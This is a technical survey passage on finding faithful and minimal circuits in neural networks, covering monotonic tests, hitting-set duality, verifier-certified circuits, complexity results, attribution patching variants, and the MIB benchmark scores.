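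The proof compares a circuit with a version that has one extra component. In the larger circuit, the extra component computes its own value while the components outside the circuit keep their patched values. Because values can be combined freely, this combination is one of the patches under which the smaller circuit has already passed. The smaller circuit can therefore produce every output that the larger one can, so the larger circuit's worst error can't be greater.

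Free combination is a strong condition. Within one layer, it means that the natural activations fill a box aligned with the neurons' axes, which Grant and colleagues showed is the only shape for which patching never creates unnatural combinations. Across layers, the condition is even stricter. In a plain feedforward network, the first layer's values determine the second layer's, so the first layer's values on one image can occur with the second layer's values on another only if the second layer is identical on both. Read literally, the condition therefore requires that the second layer not vary at all over the region. Hadad and colleagues report no check of this condition in their experiments. A test can be monotonic without it, but then the stronger guarantees rest on an unproved assumption.

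### Breaking sets and the smallest circuit

Greedy removal can miss the smallest circuit even when the test is monotonic. Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, give an example that uses input features instead of internal components. Their network has three inputs, all set to 1, and an explanation is a set of inputs that fixes the classification whatever values the others take. This kind of test is always monotonic, because fixing more inputs leaves fewer ways to change the classification. Both {1, 2} and {3} are explanations, and neither contains a smaller one. A greedy search ends at {3} if it tries removing input 1 first, but at the larger set {1, 2} if it tries removing input 3 first.

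Breaking sets, which Hadad and colleagues call blocking sets, can be used to find the smallest circuit. Under a monotonic test, a circuit passes exactly when it shares at least one component with every breaking set. If a circuit shares no components with some breaking set, it lies entirely within the rest of the network, which fails, so the circuit fails too. Conversely, if a circuit fails, the components outside it form a breaking set that shares nothing with it.

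A hitting set of a collection is a set that shares a member with every set in the collection. The smallest circuit is therefore the smallest hitting set of all the breaking sets and, by the same reasoning, the smallest breaking set is the smallest hitting set of all the circuits. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proved a duality of this kind for input features, and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces the idea to the computer scientist Raymond Reiter.

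Suppose a network has four components, in which A is essential, B and C back each other up, and D does nothing. The breaking sets are {A}, {B, C} and every set that contains either of these. A hitting set must contain A and at least one of B and C, so the smallest circuits are {A, B} and {A, C}. Conversely, both circuits contain A, so {A} is the smallest breaking set.

The algorithm that Hadad and colleagues build on this duality works up from small breaking sets:

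1. Remove each component on its own from the full network and record which removals make it fail.
2. Compute the smallest set that hits every breaking set found so far, and test it as a circuit.
3. If it passes, stop. Otherwise go on to pairs, then triples and so on, skipping any group that contains a known breaking set, and return to step 2 after each size.

In the example, removing each of the four components alone shows that only A's removal breaks the network. The smallest hitting set is then {A}, which fails as a circuit. Three pairs don't contain A, and removing one of them, {B, C}, breaks the network. The smallest hitting set grows to {A, B} or {A, C}, and either one passes. The search has used nine tests. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-complete, but modern solvers often do it quickly, and it needs no further runs of the network.

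An unfinished search also gives a lower bound on the size of every circuit, because any circuit must hit all the breaking sets found so far and so must be at least as large as the current hitting set. Greedy removal gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit. Bassan and Katz use these two bounds to measure how far an explanation can be from the smallest one. If greedy removal finds an explanation of size 7 and the lower bound is 5, the explanation is at most 1.4 times the size of the smallest one.

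These guarantees depend on monotonicity. In the XOR network, removing any one of v1 to v5 makes the network fail, so the smallest hitting set contains all five. That set passes, so the algorithm stops and returns five as the smallest possible size, even though v1 passes alone.

### Certified circuits in small image networks

These algorithms work with any test, including the usual one of running the circuit on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues also ran them with a verifier, a program that tries either to prove that no input in a continuous region leads to a forbidden output or to find one that does. Verifiers normally examine a single network, so they combined the full network and a copy of it into one larger network with a shared input. In the copy, every component outside the circuit outputs zero. The forbidden output is a gap of more than δ between the full network's logit for the correct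 class and the copy's. If the verifier proves that no input in the region produces such a gap, the circuit is faithful on the whole region.

The experiments used four small image networks, one each for handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and images of runways (TaxiNet). The components were single neurons in the MNIST network and filters, which are small pattern detectors applied across an image, in the other three. For each circuit, the researchers took three images, usually of the same class, and ran one greedy pass. The sampled version tested each removal on the three images alone, while the certified version used the verifier to check the regions around them. The region around an image consisted of all images that differ from it by at most ε in any pixel.

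| Network | Components | Sampled: size | Sampled: held over whole region | Sampled: time | Certified: size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

(For MNIST the paper also gives 31 components, but layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons make 34.)

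All the certified circuits held over the whole region by construction, since every removal had to pass that check. Their small increase in size is more informative. On CIFAR-10, they averaged fewer than three more filters than the sampled circuits, though each took about 50 minutes to find, some 13,000 times as long as a sampled one. The sampled circuits failed mainly by leaving out components. On MNIST, a certified circuit had on average 4.1 neurons that its sampled counterpart lacked, while the sampled circuit had 0.8 that the certified one lacked.

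The size also depends on how strict the test is. When the researchers raised ε on MNIST from 0.01 to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits held over the whole region, and the certified ones grew to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. When they required only that the correct class keep half of its lead over the runner-up, the certified circuits shrank from 15.8 neurons to 12.0. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that a circuit stays stable when the dataset used to find it changes. Its circuits had up to 80% fewer components than those of standard methods, but the guarantee doesn't cover size.

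In a second experiment, Hadad and colleagues kept the image fixed and varied the replacement values. Components outside the circuit could receive the activations that the full network produces on any image in the region. Circuits found with zero ablation withstood all such replacements in 38% to 58% of cases, depending on the network, and those found with mean ablation in 33% to 63%. These figures exclude checks that timed out, which made up 31% of the total on CIFAR-10.

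This second test is weaker than it sounds because the replacement values come from images almost identical to the original, so the components outside the circuit still carry nearly the right information. If the region shrank to the original image alone, the replacement values would equal the clean ones and even an empty circuit would pass. Consistent with this, the certified circuits on MNIST grew from an average of 11.3 neurons at ε = 0.005 to 23.2 at ε = 0.05. The certificate therefore shows that a circuit tolerates small disturbances elsewhere in the network, but not that it could produce the answer with everything else disabled.

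The experiment on minimality combined both checks on 50 individual MNIST images. For each image, the researchers looked for breaking sets of up to three neurons. This could require checking up to 6,579 groups, so they split the work across 14 parallel processes. Binary search was the fastest method but left the largest circuits, greedy removal took longer and found smaller ones, and the hitting-set method was the slowest. No greedy circuit was smaller than the lower bound, and some matched it, which makes them the smallest possible if the test is monotonic. A circuit below the bound would have disproved monotonicity, so the results don't contradict it. In one case, the search removed every neuron and the empty circuit still passed. The researchers excluded that case, but it is to be expected when the replacement values are so close to the clean ones.

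Each query has a time limit of 30 to 45 seconds. If a query times out, the verifier has neither proved the circuit faithful nor found an input on which it fails. A search that then keeps the component it was testing for removal preserves the guarantee of faithfulness but weakens that of minimality, because nobody has shown that the circuit needs the component.

### Exact checks on transformers

The MNIST network has only 10,479 parameters. Current verifiers can handle some image networks with millions, but transformers remain difficult, partly because attention multiplies activations together. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified a circuit in a model about the size of GPT-2 small, but only after rebuilding the model without its normalisation layers and replacing a head's learned attention pattern with a short program that selects tokens by their identity and position.

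The verified circuit decides whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. Its three edges run from the token input to the first MLP block, from there to one attention head, and from the head to the logits. On a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, the circuit always chooses the right mark, and removing any one edge changes the choice on 640 of them. This establishes local minimality, which Somani says isn't global minimality. Here it also implies subset-minimality, because the edges form a single chain and removing any of them cuts the output off from the prompt.

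The full model also has a backup for the circuit's attention head. When Somani disabled that head and another from an earlier version of the circuit, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. Somani got the same result before replacing any attention patterns with programs, so the programs did not create the backup. Disabling the whole earlier circuit, however, left only 710 correct choices, little better than guessing.

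The attempt to find a small exact circuit failed on a nearly identical task, choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket. Before replacing any heads, Somani searched for circuits on one set of prompts and tested them on new ones. One sparse circuit was right on 247 of 256 new prompts, and another, from a search with more prompts, was right on 255 of 256. The only circuit that was right on every new prompt, 512 out of 512, had 340 edges and kept all 144 attention heads.

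## How hard a minimal set is to find in the worst case

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Even if a researcher knew that the smallest breaking set had exactly ten heads, there would be about 8 × 10¹⁴ candidates, and testing them all at a thousand runs a second would take about 24,000 years. At the same speed, testing all 10,296 pairs would take only ten seconds, and testing all 481 million sets of five would take less than six days.

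A search can be easy even when there are a huge number of candidates. For example, there are exponentially many ways to connect a group of towns by cable, but an engineer can find the cheapest quickly by repeatedly adding the cheapest link that doesn't close a loop. Adolfi and colleagues asked whether circuits and breaking sets can also be found quickly. For most versions of the problem, they proved that no fast method exists if two standard conjectures of computer science are true.

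### What "hard" means

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the work of solving it grows with its size, n. A problem counts as tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" is easy to check. One example is whether a network has a breaking set of at most ten neurons. Anyone given such a set can confirm it by running the network with those neurons removed, however long the set took to find. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and an NP-complete problem is both NP-hard and in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. coNP is the class of yes-or-no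 questions for which a "no" is easy to check.

The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains questions such as "Is there a set of ten neurons that works for every input?" Even checking a proposed set may be infeasible, because 50 binary inputs have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, describe this level as the problems that would be in NP if NP questions could be answered instantly.

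An NP-hard problem can still be manageable if the running time grows exponentially only in a quantity that stays small. For example, if an algorithm could find a breaking set of k heads among n in 2ᵏ × n runs, finding ten heads among 144 would take about 147,000 runs, or two and a half minutes. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in k if it has an algorithm like this, where the power of n doesn't depend on k. If a problem is W[1]-hard or W[2]-hard in k, the second conjecture implies that no such algorithm exists, so the power of n has to keep rising with k, as it does in a search through every set of size k.

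A researcher might also settle for a set that is nearly the smallest. A problem is inapproximable, in the main sense used here, if no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within any constant factor of the smallest size, whether that factor is 2 or 100.

### The search problems and their difficulty

Adolfi and colleagues study multilayer perceptrons, in which each layer of neurons feeds the next and there is no attention. The components are single neurons, and each problem comes with a size limit k:

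- Ablation: find at most k neurons whose removal changes the output.
- Clamping: find at most k neurons that change the output when they are all set to one given value.
- Patching: find at most k neurons that, when they receive their values from input y during a run on input x, make the network give its output for y.
- Sufficient circuit: find at most k neurons that produce the network's output on their own.
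- Necessary circuit: find at most k neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit.

Solutions to the first three are breaking sets in this report's sense. A necessary circuit is a stricter kind of breaking set. Removing it always breaks the answer because no sufficient circuit remains. But when the test is not monotonic, a breaking set need not be a necessary circuit. In the XOR network, removing v2 alone changes the output, but v2 is not a necessary circuit because v1 is a sufficient circuit that doesn't contain it.

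Each problem has a local version, for one known input or a finite list of them, and a global version, for every possible input.

| Problem | Known input | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation, clamping or patching | NP-complete | NP-hard, at most second level |
| Sufficient circuit | NP-complete | second-level complete |
| Necessary circuit | NP-hard, at most second level | NP-hard, at most second level |
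| Quasi-minimal circuit or patch of any size | polynomial time | open |
| Subset-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | open | open |

Nearly all experiments on language models test a circuit on a list of prompts, so they address only the local version of the problem. This version is easier than the global one, although the results seem to apply globally. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap in difficulty partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset often fail elsewhere.

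The last row concerns the third of the four grades of minimality. It is unknown whether any polynomial-time method can always return a circuit with no removable group when the test isn't monotonic.

Counting sufficient circuits is probably harder than finding one. Even for a single known input, counting those within a size limit is #P-complete, and Barceló and colleagues note that most researchers believe #P problems are harder than those at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A count would show how likely a rough search is to find a good circuit.

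### Why patching is hard

To prove that a problem is hard, researchers usually rewrite a known hard problem as the new one. For patching, the known hard problem is dominating set. On a map of towns, the task is to find the smallest number of fire stations such that every town has a station or neighbours a town with one.

The proof turns any such map into a network with five layers:

1. Each town has an input neuron.
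2. Each town has a copy neuron, which passes the input on.
3. Each town has a detector, which outputs 1 only if the copy neurons of the town and all its neighbours output 1.
4. Each town has an inverter, which turns the detector's 1 into 0 and its 0 into 1.
5. A single output neuron gives 1 only if every inverter does.

Input x is all ones, so every detector outputs 1, every inverter outputs 0, and the network outputs 0. Input y is all zeros, and the network outputs 1. The task is to run the network on x and change its output to 1 by patching in as few values from y as possible. The problem excludes the input and output neurons, since patching the output neuron would be a trivial solution.

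Patching a town's copy neuron sets it to 0, which switches off the detectors of that town and its neighbours. The output becomes 1 only when every detector is off, so for each town, its own copy neuron or a neighbour's must be patched. Patching a detector or an inverter instead is never better, because it covers only one town, which patching that town's copy neuron would also cover. The smallest patch therefore has as many neurons as the smallest plan has fire stations.

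Suppose six towns lie in a row, numbered 1 to 6. The smallest patch is {2, 5}, because copy neuron 2 covers towns 1 to 3 and copy neuron 5 covers towns 4 to 6. The same construction works for every map, so a fast method for finding the smallest patch in any network would also be a fast method for solving the dominating set problem, which is NP-hard.

Because the two sizes are equal, the finer hardness results for dominating set also apply to patching. The network has five layers however many towns there are, so patching is hard even for shallow networks. Looking only for small patches doesn't help either. Dominating set is W[2]-hard in the number of stations, so patching is W[2]-hard in the number of patched neurons, even if the depth, the number of outputs and the largest weight are also small. A polynomial-time method that always found a patch within a constant factor of the smallest would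 do the same for fire stations, which the second conjecture rules out.

Finding the smallest set is hard even though the test here is monotonic, meaning that an extra patch never spoils the result. A greedy pass can end at {2, 5} or at {1, 4, 6}, depending on the order in which it considers the patches. Both sets are subset-minimal, so a greedy pass does not guarantee the smallest one.

A similar proof for ablation uses the dominating set problem, and ablation is just as hard to approximate. For sufficient circuits, one proof uses the problem of finding k people in a crowd who all know one another. The network has a neuron for each person and one for each pair who know each other. The smallest circuit that keeps the output consists of the neurons for k people who all know one another, the neurons for the pairs among them, and the input and output neurons. The approximation result is weaker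 here, since it rules out methods that can get arbitrarily close to the smallest size but not a method that stays within a factor of two.

If P ≠ NP, any search program that always finishes in polynomial time will miss the smallest set in some networks. This applies to ACDC and to every other program that removes components one at a time.

### What remains tractable

Adolfi and colleagues get a fast method by requiring only a quasi-minimal patch, whatever its size, which the binary search from the previous section can find. The search runs from patching no neurons, which fails, to patching all of them, which works.

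With the six copy neurons in the order 1 to 6, the search goes as follows:

- Patching {1, 2, 3} fails, because the detectors of towns 5 and 6 stay on.
- Patching {1, 2, 3, 4} fails, because the detector of town 6 stays on.
- Patching {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} works.

After three tests, the search returns five neurons, with neuron 5 as the breaking point. Removing neuron 5 from the patch returns the output to 0. Neurons 1, 3 and 4 are unnecessary, but a researcher can't tell this from the result. If the order had begun with 2 and 5, the search would have found {2, 5}, also in three tests. The order can therefore greatly affect the size of the set found, and the method allows any rule for choosing it, including one based on the network's weights or gradients.

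The number of tests grows only logarithmically with the size of the network, n, but each test is a full run, and larger networks take longer to run. The total work therefore grows as about n log n, somewhat faster than the network.

Exhaustive testing is also feasible if the researcher first narrows the search to a small group of candidate neurons. Adolfi and colleagues formulate this as a question about robustness, namely whether the network can lose any k neurons from a given group without changing its output. For a known input, the problem is coNP-complete in general but fixed-parameter tractable in the size of the group, because a group of h neurons has 2ʰ subsets however large the rest of the network is. At a thousand runs a second, 12 candidates take about four seconds, 20 take 17 minutes, 30 take 12 days and 40 take 35 years. A later section describes an experiment that tested all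 4,096 subsets of a group. A guarantee over all possible inputs also requires a small number of input neurons, because each subset must then be tested on every input.

Such a test determines every joint effect within the group, including whether its members compensate for one another. It does not show whether a smaller set exists elsewhere in the network, so the result depends on how well the method chose the candidates.

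Finding neurons that each respond to a particular concept is also easy. A researcher can check each neuron separately by testing whether its activation is above a threshold on every example of the concept and below it on every other example. The other problems are hard because they require choosing neurons jointly.

### Do these results apply to trained networks?

The proofs use networks built to encode problems such as placing fire stations, which no one trains networks to do. The theorems show that every fast method fails on some networks, but most trained networks could still be easy. They also describe how running time grows across an infinite family of networks, so they don't imply any particular running time for one fixed model such as GPT-2 small.

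Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, but argue that too little is known about it to build on, so worst-case analysis is the right place to start. They also argue that the available evidence is against such structure, because existing search methods often return unfaithful or oversized circuits and give different results on different tasks. These problems suggest they may be right, but could have other causes, such as the mismatched ablations that Miller and colleagues found.

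Redundancy is one kind of structure that could make the search easier. If many circuits can produce an answer, a rough search is more likely to find one of them. But the circuits are then competing explanations of the same answer, and the researcher has no obvious reason to prefer the one the search found.

Another difference is that the network in the proof outputs only 0 or 1, while a language model provides a graded score. In the six-town network, no single patch changes the output, so testing patches one at a time gives no guidance. If the researcher could see how many inverters are on, patching neuron 2, 3, 4 or 5 would raise the count by three, and patching 1 or 6 would raise it by two. These counts help, but a search that always takes the largest gain can still miss the minimal set. It finds {2, 5} if it starts with 2 or 5, but needs three neurons if it starts with 3 or 4. Adolfi and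 colleagues say that continuous outputs don't necessarily make a problem easier, and they suggest studying a relaxation that requires only approximate agreement in the output.

They point out that transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, so the results bear on searches over a transformer's neurons. The proofs don't deal directly with attention heads or edges, though researchers also cite them for those searches. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), which treats circuits as sets of edges in a transformer, explains that the field relies on approximations because the exact search is intractable. It then avoids part of the problem by giving every edge a real number instead of deciding whether to include it.

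For known inputs, another approach is to translate the hard problems into satisfiability (SAT), the question of whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Any NP-complete problem can be translated this way efficiently, and programs called SAT solvers often answer the question quickly in practice despite its worst-case hardness. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using these solvers for local circuit problems because computer scientists understand them much better than circuit-finding heuristics, but they don't report trying it. A formula for a large model would have to encode the network's arithmetic as well as the choice of components, which looks like a serious obstacle. By contrast, the solver in the previous section's hitting-set algorithm only chooses which components to test, and the tests are done by running the network or a verifier.

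The same translation isn't available for sufficient circuits that must work on all inputs, unless the second level turns out to be no harder than NP. Verifiers can check a proposed circuit over a continuous region of inputs, but they don't determine which circuit to check. Hadad and colleagues note that verifiers can give exact answers if the network and the conditions are piecewise linear, as they are with ReLU activations, though they often use approximate bounds to save time.

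### The same question about input features

Barceló and colleagues use the term "sufficient reason" for a set of input features that fixes a prediction, like those in Bassan and Katz's example. They show that finding the smallest sufficient reason in a multilayer perceptron is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and that checking whether a proposed set is sufficient is coNP-complete. Adolfi and colleagues later proved that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer.

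This makes finding the smallest sufficient reason harder than finding the smallest sufficient circuit for a known input, which is NP-complete. Ablation gives the neurons outside a circuit one fixed value, so a single run checks the circuit. But the features outside a sufficient reason can take any combination of values, and a check has to cover them all. Checking a circuit is hard for the same reason if it must withstand every possible replacement value. The counterpart of a breaking set is a set of features whose change alters the prediction. Finding the smallest one is NP-complete, as it is for ablation.

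The smallest sufficient reason is easier to find for simpler models. For a perceptron with no hidden layer, finding it takes only polynomial time, because each feature contributes separately and the researcher can fix the features whose changes could do the most to alter the prediction. For a class of diagrams that includes decision trees, finding the smallest reason is still NP-complete, but checking whether a given set of features is sufficient takes only polynomial time.

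A large audit can be practical when checking is easy. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) asks which inputs a fixed system could lose without changing any of its decisions. If the system is a compact program, deciding whether even one input is unnecessary is coNP-complete. Simas nevertheless completed such an audit for a digit classifier built from decision trees. The classifier takes 16 image blocks as input, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve every prediction on 510 held-out images, but 15 were needed to do so for all 4.3 billion possible combinations of block values.

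Each leaf of a decision tree gives the same prediction for a whole box of inputs, so Simas could compare the boxes instead of running the classifier 4.3 billion times. Dropping a set of blocks is unsafe exactly when two boxes with different predictions overlap on all the remaining blocks. A trained neural network does not come with a short list of such boxes.

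## Scoring components one at a time

Searching through sets takes so much computation that most researchers who study language models instead score each component separately, sort the components by score and keep as many of the top ones as they need. The computation then grows with the number of components rather than the number of sets. Estimates based on gradients reduce it much further but are somewhat less accurate.

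### Exact patching and ACDC

The most direct score for a component is the change in the output when a researcher patches that component alone. Each pair of clean and corrupted prompts takes one run per prompt plus one run per component. At the thousand runs a second assumed in the previous section, scoring all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small takes about half a minute for one pair and nine hours for 1,000 pairs. Larger models have more components and run more slowly. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, needed 97 minutes to score just the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B on their slowest task.

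ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, also needs up to one run per edge, but it removes edges as it goes:

1. Start at the logits and work back towards the input, taking each node's incoming edges in turn.
2. Write the corrupted value into an edge and measure how much this adds to the KL divergence from the full model.
3. If the increase is below a threshold τ, leave the corrupted value in place for good. Otherwise restore the edge.

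ACDC tests each edge in a network from which it has already removed some others. It can therefore keep a backup edge that seems useless in the intact network, if it has already removed the edge that the backup replaces. But the result depends on the order of the tests, and the tests can't run in parallel. The threshold τ controls the size of the circuit only indirectly, so a researcher who wants 300 edges has to try several values.

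### Attribution patching

In 2023 Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching, which estimates all the scores at once. A backward pass through a network computes the gradient of the output M, which gives the rate at which M would change with each activation. If a component's activation is a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupted one, the estimated effect of patching it is

(a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a.

For a vector, this means multiplying each entry of the change by the matching entry of the gradient and adding the products. Suppose a head's output is (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one, a change of (−2, 0), and the gradient is (0.5, 3). The estimate is −2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = −1, so patching the head should lower the logit difference by 1. The second entry has the larger gradient but contributes nothing, because it is the same on both prompts.

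The version for edges is called edge attribution patching (EAP). It scores an edge from u to v by multiplying the change in u's output by the gradient at v's input. Scoring all 32,491 edges takes two forward passes, one on each prompt, to get the change for every u, and one backward pass on the clean prompt to get the gradient for every v.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) found that, averaged over tasks, this estimate recovered known circuits better than earlier automated methods. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) argued against using overlap to measure success, because it found that two methods could both produce circuits that overlapped highly with a reference circuit even though one method's circuits were clearly less faithful.

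### Where the gradient misleads

Attribution patching assumes that the output keeps changing at the rate measured on the clean prompt. Suppose the output is min(a, 1), which rises with a until a reaches 1 and is flat after that. If the clean activation is 3 and the corrupted one is 0, patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, a true effect of 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect. With the gradient from the corrupted run, which is 1, the estimate would be 3.

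Integrated gradients, a method first developed for scoring inputs, averages the gradient over several points between the two values. At the points 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3, the gradients are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average of 0.25 by the change of 3 gives an estimate of 0.75. Using more points doesn't always improve the estimate. Five points give 0.6, while a hundred give 0.99.

Hanna and colleagues combined this idea with EAP. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in m steps, runs the network on each blend and averages the gradients:

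score = (a′ − a) · (1/m) Σ ∂M/∂(input of v), summed over the m blends.

The EAP-IG experiments use five steps. EAP-IG can also score edges by KL divergence. Plain attribution patching can't, because the clean run's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient there is zero and every edge would score zero. A variant of EAP-IG blends activations instead of inputs, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers.

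AtP*, which Kramár and colleagues proposed in 2024, corrects two failures of attribution patching. The first occurs when nearly all the attention weight is on one token. The weights then barely respond to small changes, so the gradient can miss the effect of a large one. AtP* recomputes the weights exactly instead. The second failure occurs when a component raises the output along one route and lowers it along another, and the two contributions nearly cancel. A small error in either can hide the component. AtP* repeats the backward pass, leaving out a different layer's contribution each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates.

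For one pair of prompts in GPT-2 small, the approximate costs are:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, all edges | 32,493 | 0 |
| ACDC | up to 32,493 | 0 |
| EAP | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs, five steps | 6 | 5 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations, five steps | 60 | 60 |
| AtP*, nodes only | 2, plus recomputed attention | 12 |

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error in attribution patching to the layers after the patched component. If δ is the change in the activation, then

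true effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder,

where H contains the second derivatives of the output, which describe how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. In three model families, the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own nonlinearity, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Zhang and Wang argue that AtP* falls short because it, too, makes only local repairs.

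Their correction adds the second term. Applied in five small steps, it cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. But a researcher has to compute it separately for each component, and the five steps take five forward and ten backward passes. Patching the component directly takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer, so it seems the better way to check a short list of doubtful components.

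### A common benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark so that researchers could compare such methods on equal terms. It covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and tasks that include IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The benchmark fills in corrupted values everywhere else and computes the normalised faithfulness f for each size. Two scores then summarise the curve of f against the share k of edges kept:

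CPR = ∫ f dk, and CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. Mueller and colleagues intend CPR for finding components that help the model do the task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including what works against the right answer.

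A method whose circuits match the model at every size gets a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. If another method's circuits have a faithfulness of 3 at every size up to half the edges, and the curve then falls in a straight line to 1 for the whole network, its CPR is 2.5 and its CMD is 1.5. It scores far better on CPR than a perfect match because f has no upper limit and CPR counts any excess over 1 as a gain. Leaving out components that oppose the answer can produce such an excess, as with the scores above 100% described earlier.

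CPR also gives little weight to small circuits. Seven of the ten sizes contain at most 10% of the edges, but together they cover only a tenth of the area. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that even a random ordering scores about 0.25, only because f rises from about 0 with half the network to 1 with all of it. CMD uses the same linear scale, so it too gives little weight to the sizes that matter most in a search for a minimal set.

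### Exact scores against estimates

A 2025 shared task invited researchers to submit new methods to the benchmark, and three teams entered the part on circuits. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of several methods. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores and changed how edges are selected afterwards. These results combine figures from Mueller and colleagues with those of Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Each cell gives CPR, then CMD:

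| Edge scores | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| Mondorf and colleagues | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |

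On GPT-2 small, exact patching beats both of the estimates derived from it, but on Qwen, EAP-IG does much better than the exact scores it approximates. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done worse because it ran so slowly that they had to use fewer examples. More fundamentally, they note that the exact effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together.

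The direction of patching matters even more than the approximation. When Arora and colleagues ranked whole nodes by exact patching, noising scores gave an average CPR of about 1.15 over twelve combinations of model and task, while denoising scores gave 0.28, hardly better than a random order. A likely reason is that a late head's clean output already includes the earlier heads' contributions, which is also why three heads sufficed in Asiaee's IOI test. Denoising therefore gives the earlier heads low scores, although the benchmark's circuits depend on them.

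AtP* performs about the same as ordinary attribution patching here. On the eight combinations for which Arora and colleagues report both methods, their CPRs differ by at most 0.03.

### Matryoshka Attribution

Arora and colleagues' own method learns the scores by training. All scores start at zero, and each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a pair of prompts and a random budget k, the number of components to keep.
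2. Turn each score s into a weight between 0 and 1, using σ(s + c), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and c is chosen so that the weights add up to k.
3. Run the network on the clean prompt, blending each component's own value with its corrupted value according to its weight.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the right answer gains.

With three components whose scores are 2, 0 and −2, a budget of one gives weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A budget of two raises them to 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Since every weight rises with the budget, circuits of different sizes nest like the dolls the method is named after. Training measures each component while others are partly ablated, so its single final score can reflect some of their joint effects.

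Training takes 500 steps for nodes and 5,000 for edges, with one backward pass per step. The edge version therefore needs as many backward passes as five-step EAP-IG on 1,000 pairs of prompts. In September 2026 it ranked first on the benchmark's leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

Much of this lead comes from overshooting. CPR is essentially the average of f over all sizes, so the circuits with a CPR of 5.6 average more than five times the model's normalised logit difference. Their CMD is therefore at least about 4.6, compared with about 0.7 for random edges. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same pattern for nodes. They summed 1 − CMD over the twelve combinations, so a perfect match would total 12. The Matryoshka circuits totalled 1.0, and circuits from their own method, which searches over sets, totalled 9.1.

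Arora and colleagues recognise that CPR can reward overshooting and propose a second score, compactness. It measures how often a circuit still ranks the right answer above the wrong one, and it spaces circuit sizes logarithmically so that small circuits count for more. Of the measures, this is the closest to the search for a small sufficient set. For nodes, their method averages 0.48 on the validation data, about the same as the 0.47 for ten-step integrated gradients, a much older method.

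### From a ranking to a set

Ranking edges by score doesn't determine how many to keep. Hanna and colleagues tried circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 if none was faithful, aiming to recover at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges. A different performance threshold would give a different circuit from the same scores.

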